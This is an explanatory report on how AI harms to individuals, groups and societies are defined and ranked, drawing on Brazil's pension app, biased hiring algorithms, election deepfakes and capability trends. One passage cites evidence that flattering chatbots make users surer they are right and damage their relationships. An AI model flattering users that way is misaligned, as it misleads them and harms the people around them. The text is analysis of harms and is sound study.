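# Individual, Group and Societal Harms from AI: Which Matter Most as Capabilities Grow

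## Harm, risk and capability: the ideas needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm one person, a group, or an interest that everyone in a society shares. For example, a faulty AI decision about benefits can leave someone without an income, and a fabricated video can damage an election even for voters who never watched it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about which of these harms should take priority. Many of them think the answer changes as AI systems become more capable, and that some of the attention now given to individual harms will need to shift to societal ones. They also use some ordinary words, such as harm, risk and severity, in technical senses, and do not always mean the same things by them.

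### Three cases

Josélia de Brito, a 55-year-old former sugarcane worker in northeast Brazil, applied for her retirement pension through Meu INSS, the social security institute's app. The app rejected her application at once because the system had identified her as a man. Appeals must go through the same app and take 278 days on average, according to Rest of World's *Brazil’s AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025). De Brito, who cannot read, had her daughter file her claims. She got the pension the following month, but only because she knew someone at the farm workers' confederation and her case went straight to the institute's directors. The institute says its automated decisions follow the same legal criteria as conventional ones.

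The second case concerns a group. Between 2018 and 2022 the company pymetrics screened about 4 million job applications for 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as altruism and appetite for risk, and an algorithm then marked each application "recommend" or "do not recommend". Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* and applied the "four-fifths rule" of US regulators, under which a tool needs scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, the algorithm passed, with recommendation rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when each position was tested separately, about 26% of the applications from Black applicants turned out to be for positions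 where the algorithm failed by disadvantaging Black applicants. If recommendation rates had been equal, 40,000 more applications from Asian and Black candidates would have been recommended, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026).

In the third case the victim is harder to identify. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, someone circulated a fabricated video in which the candidate Catherine Connolly said the election was cancelled and she was withdrawing. It urged her supporters not to vote. She won anyway, according to *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026). In the 2026 US midterm campaign, the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton ran an advertisement in which a realistic AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered Talarico's real remarks with some wording changed. Nate Persily of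 Stanford, interviewed in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), worries less about voters falling for fakes than about bad actors dismissing real footage as fake. Chatbots are little help to voters who are unsure what is real. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

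An official with money for only one remedy could pay staff to review complicated rural claims by hand, as a representative of Brazil's farm workers has asked. The official could instead pay independent researchers to audit hiring tools job by job, or fund something like the system that the UK's Electoral Commission is developing, which should warn candidates of a significant deepfake (a realistic fabricated video or recording) within three hours of its posting. Money spent on one remedy is unavailable for the other two, so the choice implies a ranking even if nobody writes it down. The cases also have no common unit. De Brito lost time and income, the job applicants lost a chance at an interview, and Irish voters lost something that no single voter owned.

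### What counts as a harm

*Beyond the individual*, by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), defines harm from AI as a wrongful setback to an interest, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg. An interest is anything a person has a stake in, such as health, income or a good name. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, which covers almost anything that leaves a person worse off, but it includes non-physical harm, such as the breach of a right.

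Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, explains that Feinberg defined harm as the overlap of two common meanings, setting back someone's interests and treating someone unjustly. A branch that falls on the tree's owner hurts them, but nobody has wronged them. Feinberg's own example is a person so frail that a sneeze could knock them over. The fall would be a real setback, but the sneezer would have done nothing wrong, and the frail person could not ask the government to stop people sneezing.

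De Brito's case fits easily, since the institute eventually accepted her claim. The hiring case is harder. No one has a right to a particular job, so a rejection is not by itself a harm in this sense. But applicants have an interest in fair consideration, and unequal recommendation rates are evidence that some did not get it, though they don't show which ones. Whoever made the Irish video plainly did wrong, but Connolly won, so if there was a harm, it probably fell on the voters' interest in knowing what their candidates have said. Whether that is one shared interest or many private ones is a separate question.

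To say that an interest has been set back, one also has to know where it stood before. Cohen calls this the baseline problem and illustrates it with a man in a boat who turns away from a drowning woman. He has taken nothing from her if the baseline is her situation when he arrived, but perhaps he has if it is where people normally are, on dry land. The same problem arises whenever software replaces a slow office. When the Brazilian institute added AI to its app in 2018, it had around 2 million requests pending, and the nearest office to de Brito was four hours away by bus. Compared with that, the app looks like an improvement for many people, and de Brito was relieved at first to have it. But the refusal was a harm if the baseline is what the law promised her.

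Feinberg held that bad luck and natural events can block a person's interests, but that only human beings, alone or in organisations, can "invade" them. An earthquake therefore does harm in the ordinary sense but not in the legal one. This view places any wrong involving an AI system with the people who build, buy or run it. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and thousands of residents had their hours cut. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over the algorithm, found that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). The carelessness there was human, but damage that no careful developer could have foreseen would be a harder case, and a strict follower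 of Feinberg might have to class it as a misfortune.

The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Cohen quotes, calls the existing definitions of harm a "mess" and would replace the concept. Cohen answers that some cases are beyond dispute, and that one can reason from those to the doubtful ones. That seems good enough for sorting AI harms, provided people say which baseline they are using.

### How bad a harm is, and how much it matters

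Gravity is how bad a harm is for each person who suffers it. Reach is how many people it affects. Losing the pension one lives on is graver than missing an interview, but the hiring algorithms affected far more people than the mistake in de Brito's record did. Irreversibility, or how hard a harm is to put right, also matters. The institute corrected her record within weeks, but a country cannot easily repair an election if it learns after the count that a fake video decided the result. Severity is how bad a harm is overall, taking gravity, reach and irreversibility together. No agreed formula combines them. Multiplying gravity by reach can rank a small loss to millions above the ruin of one person, and moral philosophers have long argued about whether that is right.

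The scale of a harm, which is easy to confuse with its reach, depends on whose interest the harm sets back: one person's, a group's or a whole society's. On this usage, forty thousand missing recommendations make up a group harm with a long reach rather than a societal one, because each was an individual applicant's loss. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, uses a broader definition that also counts harms to individuals and groups as "societal-scale" once they are sufficiently widespread.

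Capability is what an AI system can do, as distinct from how widely people use it. In the hiring case, the harm grew through use. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random profiles, which is modest machine learning compared with a modern chatbot. But some of the models screened applicants for several companies, so a "do not recommend" at one company guaranteed the same result at another. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. A convincing fake of a political candidate depends much more directly on capability, because the software has to produce a face and voice that voters believe are real. A rise in recorded AI harms could therefore come from more capable systems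 or wider use, and the raw count is not enough to determine which.

The salience of a harm is how much moral attention it deserves, which may be quite different from the attention it gets. De Brito's claim got attention because she had a contact in the right place, but claimants without one deserved it just as much. The priority of a harm is its rank when someone allocates limited money, time or law-making. Priority depends partly on salience, but also on cost and on whether any remedy works. A less salient harm that is quick to fix can sensibly rank above a more salient one that no one knows how to prevent.

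### Four meanings of "risk"

So far the harms have been ones that already happened. For harms that may or may not come, people speak of risk, and they mean several things by it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates four meanings:

- An unwanted event that may occur, as when someone lists an AI takeover among the risks of the century.
- The cause of such an event. People who call poor testing "a risk" are using the word this way.
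- The probability of the event: "the risk of a wrong answer is 5%".
- The probability multiplied by the loss, which statisticians call the expected loss.

The last of these entered risk analysis through a study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975 and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Kasirzadeh gives a medical example. If a language model gives incorrect medical advice in 1% of consultations, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, then

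0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 per consultation.

This calculation assumes that every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim. If only one in ten did, the expected loss would fall from $5,000 to $500. Expected loss also doesn't distinguish smaller, likelier losses from rare, huge ones. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $500 million also has an expected loss of $5,000, but a hospital could budget for the smaller losses and might not survive the huge one. Anyone who thinks the rare, huge loss is worse needs a reason other than expected loss.

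The calculation also needs a probability. Decision theorists speak of "risk" when the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known. Strictly, probabilities are known only in textbook cases such as dice and coins. Real cases range from parts with a long record of failures to new parts whose failure rates experts can only estimate, and AI harms vary in the same way. The Brazilian app produced around 34,300 refusals to rural workers in one January and about 53,400 the January before, so an auditor could check a sample and estimate how many were wrong. There are no cases to sample for a disaster that has never occurred, so any probability given for it is a judgement.

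### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is the chance of a very large loss. Some writers define "very large" by a number of deaths or a sum of money and others set no threshold, so two estimates of "catastrophic risk" may refer to quite different events. Existential risk is more extreme. Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the term for outcomes that would bring human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A disaster that killed 100 million people but left the rest able to rebuild would be catastrophic by any ordinary threshold, but not existential.

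Even "existential", the stricter term, is defined in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in terms of all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which need not be human. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the term mainly for extinction, since most of the AI debate is about that. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count as existential under Ord's definition but not under this narrower one. The paper also shows that prominent writers, both alarmed and sceptical, use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Two forecasts may therefore give percentages for different outcomes, so readers should check the definitions before comparing them.

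### The claim and its three parts

This report examines the claim that as AI systems become more capable, moral attention should move from harms to individuals towards harms to groups and whole societies. Parts of this claim appear in two works, but both concern a gap in the law that could exist even if AI never improved again. Smuha calls for a shift "beyond the individual" because European law relies heavily on individuals to bring complaints, and a harm to democracy or the rule of law may leave no single person with a strong enough case. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's trade agency, similarly argues that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

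The full claim contains three separate claims, and they call for different kinds of support.

The empirical part is the claim that more capable systems will make larger-scale harms more likely or worse, relative to smaller-scale ones. Incident records, experiments and forecasts are relevant to this claim, as is the proposed mechanism by which greater capability leads to wider harm.

The evaluative part is about which harms matter more. More data would not settle this, because people who agreed on exactly which harms were coming could still disagree about whether a slight loss of trust across a whole electorate outweighs the loss of one woman's pension, or whether the two can be compared at all.

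The practical part of the question is where effort should go. That depends on what each remedy costs, how well it works, who already funds it, and whether attention to one scale of harm reduces attention to another. Some critics say that talk of existential risk draws resources away from addressing the harms of existing systems, and Swoboda and colleagues set out this reasoning as a formal argument to test it. But budgets can grow, and a single safeguard may reduce harm at more than one scale.

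A person can accept any one of these parts and reject the others. The official with money for one remedy might believe that election fakes are getting worse faster than pension errors and matter more, but still hire the Brazilian caseworkers because that spending would prevent the most harm.

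## Telling individual, group and societal harms apart

Suppose police use a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with people of colour than with white people, and officers stop a man because it wrongly matched him to a suspect. Smuha uses a biased system of this kind to distinguish three harms, which she calls individual, collective and societal.

The man suffers an individual harm because he is an identifiable person and the police have wrongly set back his interest in freedom from discrimination. Other people of colour who pass the cameras have the same interest, and the setbacks to all of them together make up the collective, or group, harm, even if they are strangers who share only their skin colour. The societal harm is to a different interest, which everyone in the country has, in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. The system has not discriminated against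 a white pensioner in a village without cameras, but she shares this interest, and the police have damaged it.

The three harms can overlap. Smuha says a societal harm may include individual and group harms, but its impact goes beyond them. She gives the example of officials who use AI systems to award benefits or detect tax fraud. A claimant who gets a wrong decision suffers an individual harm. But if the officials cannot judge whether the system has applied the law correctly, nobody is properly accountable for the decisions, and that weakens the rule of law even for people who never claim anything. Arkansas's home-care algorithm fits this description well. Requiring an official to sign off each decision may not help much in an office with a long backlog, where officials see a thorough review as another delay.

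### Why individual complaints miss societal harm

In each of these examples, an individual can invoke a right, such as the right to non-discrimination or to a fair trial. Smuha gives three reasons why such rights still do little to address societal harm.

She calls one the knowledge gap problem. The man who was stopped may never learn that software picked him out. If he does, he still has to show that the system was biased and that the bias caused the stop, and the police and their supplier hold most of the evidence.

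The threshold problem is that an individual's harm may be too small to be worth challenging. Someone who loses ten minutes explaining himself to an officer may sensibly decide not to sue, and a thousand others may decide the same, no matter how much damage the practice does overall.

The egocentrism problem arises when people agree to a practice because they benefit from it. A user may let a free app collect personal data without knowing or caring how its use will affect anyone else. Smuha cites Salomé Viljoen's point that a company can use one person's data to target another who never shared similar data. The first person's consent doesn't protect the second, and it makes it harder for a third party to bring a case on the first person's behalf.

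The knowledge gap and the threshold problem show that private complaints are a poor way to find a separate societal harm, if one exists. They do not prove that one exists, because they also hinder remedies for purely individual harms. A more basic difficulty is that even a well-informed, determined and public-spirited claimant has to sue over a personal injury. According to van der Sloot's *The individual in the big data era*, human rights law gives individuals rights that protect their personal interests, and decides cases by weighing those interests against an interest of society. In a case about surveillance, society's interest in security may therefore count in favour of the cameras, while nobody argues for society's interest in privacy. Smuha's remedies come from environmental law, which lets people act without proving a personal injury.

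### Counting people or looking at interests

Critch and Russell count individual harms as societal once they are widespread enough, but do not say how many victims that takes. This matters less because they sort risks mainly by accountability: who built the system, whether they acted as a unified group, and whether they intended harm. In one of their examples, the "flash crash" of 2010, no one in particular was responsible when trading algorithms from various companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes.

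The crash counts as a societal harm whether the test is the number of people harmed or damage to a shared interest. Many investors lost money, and even people who own no shares depend on a working financial system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a third approach, which is to give examples. A chart in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, divides harm to people into three levels:

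- Individual: harm to a person's civil liberties, rights, physical or psychological safety, or economic opportunity.
- Group or community: for example, discrimination against part of the population.
- Societal: harm to democratic participation or access to education.

The chart lists harm to organisations separately from harm to "ecosystems", which include the global financial system, supply chains and the natural environment. The flash crash would therefore count as harm to an ecosystem rather than to people.

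These examples are easy to apply to similar cases, but they do not provide a rule for new ones. It is puzzling that access to education counts as societal, since a child who is refused a school place has plainly suffered as an individual. The reason may be that such refusals affect many children, or that everyone benefits from living among educated people. The chart is compatible with both explanations. It may also change, because NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, topics that belong mostly to the group, societal and ecosystem entries.

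### Three hard cases

Suppose a payment app wrongly takes one euro from each of a million customers. If numbers alone can make a harm societal, this one might qualify, depending on the cutoff. A million people is nearly a fifth of Ireland's population but only about 0.2% of the European Union's. Under Smuha's definition it is a group harm, because each customer lost a euro of their own. One test is whether any harm would remain if every victim received full compensation. Probably none would, unless the episode had also made people afraid to use electronic payments. No customer is likely to sue over a euro, so the threshold problem arises even without harm to a shared interest.

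In the next case, a campaign uses personal profiles to send misleading messages to 5,000 undecided voters in a close election, and none of them notices. Each loses some control over their decision but cannot complain, because they don't know it happened. Even if the campaign compensated all 5,000, the result would stand, and everyone else would live under a government that a fair contest might not have produced. Counting only the manipulated voters would make this a much smaller harm than the missing euros, which seems wrong. Critch and Russell could reply that an election affects the entire society, however many people were deceived. That is fair, but the reply relies on the interest that people share in a fair election.

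Smuha also considers the number of people affected. One misled voter among millions does not damage an election, and she says that societal harm typically comes from widespread or repeated use of a system, rarely from a single use. But she treats a large number of victims as a common cause of societal harm, whereas Critch and Russell hold that it can be enough by itself to make a harm societal.

In the last case, a boy uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate, and 300 pupils at their school see it within a week. On either definition, the main harm is a grave one to a single girl, however many pupils see the image. Other girls may then fear that they are next and avoid being photographed or stay at home, which would be a group harm. If enough of them stayed at home, the case would also fit the words "access to education" in NIST's chart, although it seems odd to call trouble in one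 school a harm to society.

Harm to the school as a community is harder to classify. In a 2023 post on a London School of Economics blog, Jun-E Tan thinks Smuha's distinction between collective and societal harm needs to be clearer, and proposes drawing society as a network, with dots for people and lines for the ties between them. An individual harm damages one dot, a collective harm damages several, and a societal harm damages the lines, including those between people whom AI has not harmed directly. Tan's example is political advertising about climate change in Europe, which reached younger people far more than older ones. If different parts of the public see such different material, trust between them may suffer.

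*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) cites evidence that people who talk to flattering chatbots become surer that they are right and less willing to settle conflicts. A chatbot can therefore damage the tie between two friends or spouses, and hurt both of them, even when only one of them uses it. In the school, the image could likewise spoil friendships between pupils who never saw it. But a quarrel between two friends also damages a tie in Tan's network, and hardly anyone would call that a societal harm. Tan still needs to specify how many damaged ties make a harm societal, or explain which ties a society depends on.

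### Whether a group can suffer more than its members do

Smuha treats a group as the sum of its members, and a group harm as the sum of the harms to them. This fits the hiring case, where researchers could add up the missing recommendations without knowing which applicants had lost one. A group can therefore have good evidence of a harm that no single member could prove, even if that harm is only the sum of harms to individuals.

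Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision making Charts* (2025) pair harms to individuals with related harms to groups. For example, a "recidivism score", which predicts whether someone will reoffend, can affect the length of one person's prison sentence. The matching group harm is that courts imprison some groups at higher rates because of historic policing data. An imprisonment rate describes a group rather than any single prisoner, but anyone can calculate it from what happened to the members, so Smuha could accept this pair and keep her definition.

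Ifländer and colleagues disagree with her more directly. They describe harms at higher levels as "qualitatively different in kind" from harms to individuals, and their main example is software that detects emotions. Studies have found that such systems misread the emotions of entire demographic groups. If a system often mistakes one group's ordinary way of speaking for anger, it responds unsuitably each time. Members of the group may also start hiding their feelings because they expect to be misunderstood. The errors may shape what other people expect of the group too, so even members who have never used the system could face a stereotype it helped to spread.

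This harm is certainly more than the sum of the misreadings, but it may not be more than the sum of the harms to members, since the person who hides her feelings and the person who faces the stereotype are both members. Ifländer and colleagues also present the feedback from software to social expectations as a possibility and do not measure it. Their argument does show that counting wrong outputs would underestimate the harm, which matters to anyone auditing such a system.

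Writers on privacy have made a similar point. An insurer could charge more to everyone who shops like people with diabetes, without knowing their names. *A Theory of Group Privacy* argues that such profiling can reduce people's autonomy and their control over their social identity even while they remain anonymous. Laws that protect only identifiable individuals would not cover this, so the paper proposes a group right to privacy. But the customers who pay more are still individuals, and each is harmed because they belong to the group.

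A stronger view is that some rights belong to the group itself. The usual example is a nation's right to govern itself, which no citizen holds separately. An outside power that took over the government would wrong the nation even if every citizen ended up richer. A company could similarly wrong a community by training an AI model on its sacred songs after the community's council had refused permission. The individual singers might not lose anything measurable, but the company would have overridden a decision that belonged to the community.

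This is much harder to say of the insurer's customers. Software grouped them without their knowledge, and the group may disappear the next time the insurer updates its model. Smuha's sum therefore seems adequate for most of the group harms discussed so far, but not for harms to communities that can make decisions together. The difference affects what a wrongdoer owes. The insurer could make amends by repaying each customer, while the company in the other example would also have to answer to the council.

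### The objection that every harm is a harm to persons

Similar doubts apply to societal harm. *You Can't Get There From Here* (2025), a paper on information science, notes that societal harms such as environmental damage and the marginalisation of some groups are "ultimately felt at the individual level". One could therefore object to the whole category. When someone rigs an election, for example, only individual voters can be worse off. If an analyst has already listed every effect on every person, adding "harm to society" would count some of those effects twice.

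Some ethicists would deny this starting point. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) describes recent work that extends moral concern to institutional processes, and even to truth, trust and democracy. But it is difficult to defend treating democracy as a victim in its own right, because it is unclear what interests it could have apart from those of people.

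Smuha does not need to go that far. She compares societal interests with the interest in a clean environment. Someone in one city may not know or care about a factory's pollution, yet it can harm people in other cities and countries, and people not yet born. Honest courts are similar, since they protect even people who will never enter one. In both cases people share the benefit, and a government cannot repair the courts for one citizen without repairing them for the rest. So a harm can fall entirely on people and still not divide into a separate loss for each of them.

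Harms to health can also be individual or societal. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) distinguishes a decline in one person's health, which it lists as a physical harm, from damage to public health, which it lists as a societal harm. Bad advice from a chatbot might make one person ill. If false claims about vaccines persuaded enough people to refuse vaccination, a disease could spread more easily and endanger even people who had ignored the claims.

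This reply seems strong enough to justify keeping the category, but double counting remains a worry. An analyst who lists both "manipulated voters" and "harm to democracy" should be able to say what the second entry adds. The objection also includes a reasonable requirement that anyone who alleges a societal harm explain which people are worse off and how, even if their losses cannot be separated. Without that explanation, "harm to society" could mean little more than a change the speaker dislikes.

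### Scale, gravity and timing

It is tempting to assume that a societal harm must be worse than an individual one. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), provides a grid that helps to show why this does not follow. One axis is scope, meaning the size of the population at risk. The other is how badly the risk would affect that population. Bostrom calls this "severity", but it is close to what the word gravity has meant so far. Part of the grid looks like this:

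| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Global warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |

Two more levels of scope cover risks to many generations and risks to all or nearly all future generations. A crushing risk of the latter kind is existential.

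A fatal car crash harms its victim far more than 0.01 °C of warming harms any one person, although the warming affects the whole planet. The hard cases differ in the same way. The missing euros have a barely noticeable effect on each of a million people, while the fake image affects mainly one girl, possibly for years.

Bostrom holds that, at equal probability, a risk becomes more serious as its scope and severity increase, so genocide is worse than a fatal crash. This rule isn't enough to compare the crash with the slight warming, because the crash is more severe but the warming has a wider scope. To make that comparison, Bostrom also assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person exists yet. People who reject those assumptions can still use the grid to describe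 risks, but they need another way to rank them.

Bostrom's scope also differs from scale in Smuha's sense. "Local" risks include those to a region or a distinct group, so a rigged national election and a biased hiring tool could both be local. The grid doesn't distinguish between damage to an interest people share and damage to interests they each hold separately.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reproduce the grid but also use a simpler scale that runs from individual and local risks through catastrophic to existential ones. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, and recovery is still possible. The scale is easy to remember, but it puts self-driving car crashes, which can kill, at the same level as bias in lending. A stolen election in a country of five million would fall far below the catastrophic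 threshold, however badly it damaged that country.

Sorting harms by scope can also confuse how far a harm spreads with how long it lasts. The grid in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had only personal, local and global levels of scope. A later version added a "transgenerational" level, which *A New Typology of Risks*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, criticises because the first three levels describe a harm's extent in space and the fourth its extent in time. A poisoned well that sickened one village for ten generations would belong on both the local and transgenerational levels.

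Even a separate axis for duration would not show when a harm begins. NIST treats this as its own question, and says that risks can be long- or short-term, systemic or localised, and high- or low-impact. Its earlier draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), adds that some risks may be latent now and grow as AI systems evolve. Smuha expects societal harms to appear later than individual ones in many cases, but there are exceptions in both directions. A worker who is 40 today could be wrongly refused a pension in the 2050s, which would be an individual harm, while voters in the 2026 US midterm campaign have already had to wonder which recordings of their candidates were real.

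## Why greater capability may produce larger harms

According to Grey and Segerie, "more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks". The chart beside this claim has risk climbing with capability towards the existential level, but they describe its curves as illustrative, so it is not evidence. The claim needs reasons, and they and other writers offer several, which fit together roughly like this:

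1. AI capability is growing fast.
2. Greater capability raises the most harm that one use, or one system, can do.
3. It also brings wider use, so a single fault reaches many people at once.
4. More capable systems act with fewer human checks.
5. Protections do not keep pace.
6. So a growing share of the expected harm from AI falls on groups and societies.

"Expected" here means probability multiplied by loss. Steps 1 to 5 are premises, and each faces at least one serious objection. The conclusion, step 6, may not follow even if all five are true.

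### How fast capability is growing

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability by a "time horizon". Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may need only minutes.

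METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a later figure of four months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and doubling every four months by 8. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

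This trend has held up fairly well in re-analyses by others. METR treats the human times as exact, although some rest on very few attempts. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for that uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The recent doublings are all at the harder end, so they probably represent more progress than some of the early ones.

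A stronger objection is that a computer can check the answers to most of these tasks, which is not true of many real-life problems. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how AI companies use their own models. One extrapolation from benchmark scores estimated that the best model on 1 September 2026 would have a horizon of 26.7 hours, meaning the length of tasks it completes 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which would make the real horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam finds that the horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew between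 June and October, but far more slowly than the forecasts had predicted.

An 80% success rate may also be the wrong standard for some harms. A hospital can't use a system that fails one time in five, but a fraudster who can easily try again may still find it useful. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. The first premise is well supported for work that computers can check, but less so for work that needs judgement. How much this matters for a given harm depends on which kind of work the harm requires.

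### The most harm that one system can do

Grey and Segerie's main reason for the second premise is that AI removes bottlenecks. With AI's help, one motivated person might do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. A cyberattack shows how this could work, because the attacker usually has to get through several steps in a row. Suppose there are five, and an unskilled attacker has a 50% chance at each. The chance of completing the attack is

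0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

If an AI system raises the chance of success at each step to 70%, the chance of completing the attack rises to about 17%. A moderate improvement at every step therefore makes the attack more than five times as likely to succeed. AI might also let each attacker try more often, enable people who could not have tried before, or coordinate the steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, describes all four effects.

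The same paper contains the best objection to the second premise. Jackson and colleagues say that capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Before a capability does any harm, somebody has to want to use it, find a target and get past the target's defences. Capability tests can show that a system is able to do something dangerous, but they are poor measures of how likely or how bad the harm would be. In the example, if a defender cut the attacker's chance of success at one of the five steps from 70% to 10%, the chance of a completed attack would fall to 2.4%, lower than it was before AI, even though the attacker's AI system would be as capable as before.

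The paper covers catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some ways people could lose control of AI. It leaves out biased algorithms and job losses, but its point about setting also applies to the hiring case. Some of pymetrics's clients chose to sort applicants into several tiers instead of just "recommend" and "do not recommend". An employer that interviews people from the middle tiers does less damage with a faulty score than one that rejects everybody below a cutoff.

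The second premise is also about the greatest possible harm, while the conclusion is about expected harm. A system could make a terrible event possible for the first time but add very little to expected harm if the event remained extremely unlikely. However, Jackson and colleagues cite risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in which AI increased the risk from every type of attack examined, though for different reasons. This is some evidence that expected harm also rises, at least for cyberattacks.

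### When many organisations share one tool

The third premise is that wide use lets one fault reach many people, so the total harm can grow even if the fault is no more common than before.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and a good applicant applies to all ten. If each employer uses a different tool and the tools' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same tool, and it always gives the same verdict on the same person, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an auditor who checked each employer separately would see no difference.

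With 1,000 good applicants, the tools make 1,000 wrongful rejections either way, but they distribute them very differently:

| Wrongful rejections per applicant | Ten independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 349 applicants | 900 applicants |
| One to nine | 651 applicants | 0 applicants |
| All ten | Almost certainly 0 | 100 applicants |

With the shared tool, more applicants avoid rejection altogether, but every employer rejects the same 100 people. Most people can cope with one or two rejections, but an applicant whom every employer rejects may be out of work for a long time. Splitting the employers between two independent tools would reduce an applicant's chance of being rejected by all of them from one in ten to one in a hundred.

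Real tools fall somewhere between these extremes. Bommasani and colleagues found that 42 pymetrics models screened applicants for more than one company, but few applicants were screened by the same model twice. More often, they were screened by different models that gave similar weight to the same game results. Applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days, so poor results from one session could count against them for most of a year.

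Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the four decisions had been independent, roughly 3% would have got none. Bommasani and colleagues also simulated wider applications and found that people would have to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Even the least successful of the 939 people in their sample got a recommendation from 52 of the 495 models.

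For comparison, they re-analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejection there was about as common as independent decisions would predict. The comparison is useful, but it probably makes older hiring methods look better than they are, because the researchers had made the invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and ten careful human recruiters might all reject a weak one too. The pymetrics data also don't show which rejections were mistakes.

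Language models may cause the same problem among employers who have never shared a supplier. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the applicants that its model ranked highest. Somewhat more applicants missed out at every firm when all the firms used one company's models, or all used the latest models, than when they picked models at random. The result for the latest models is especially relevant to the third premise, since it suggests that employers who each sensibly buy the newest model could make similar mistakes. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that language models' correlated biases make members of some groups more likely than others to be shut out by every employer.

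*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises an objection to this line of thought. Firms usually have a fixed number of jobs. If they share a ranking and hire in turn, the first firm takes the top candidate, the second takes the best of those who remain, and so on. An applicant rejected by one firm may therefore still be hired by another. With ten jobs and 100 applicants, 90 people will go without a job whether or not the firms share a tool.

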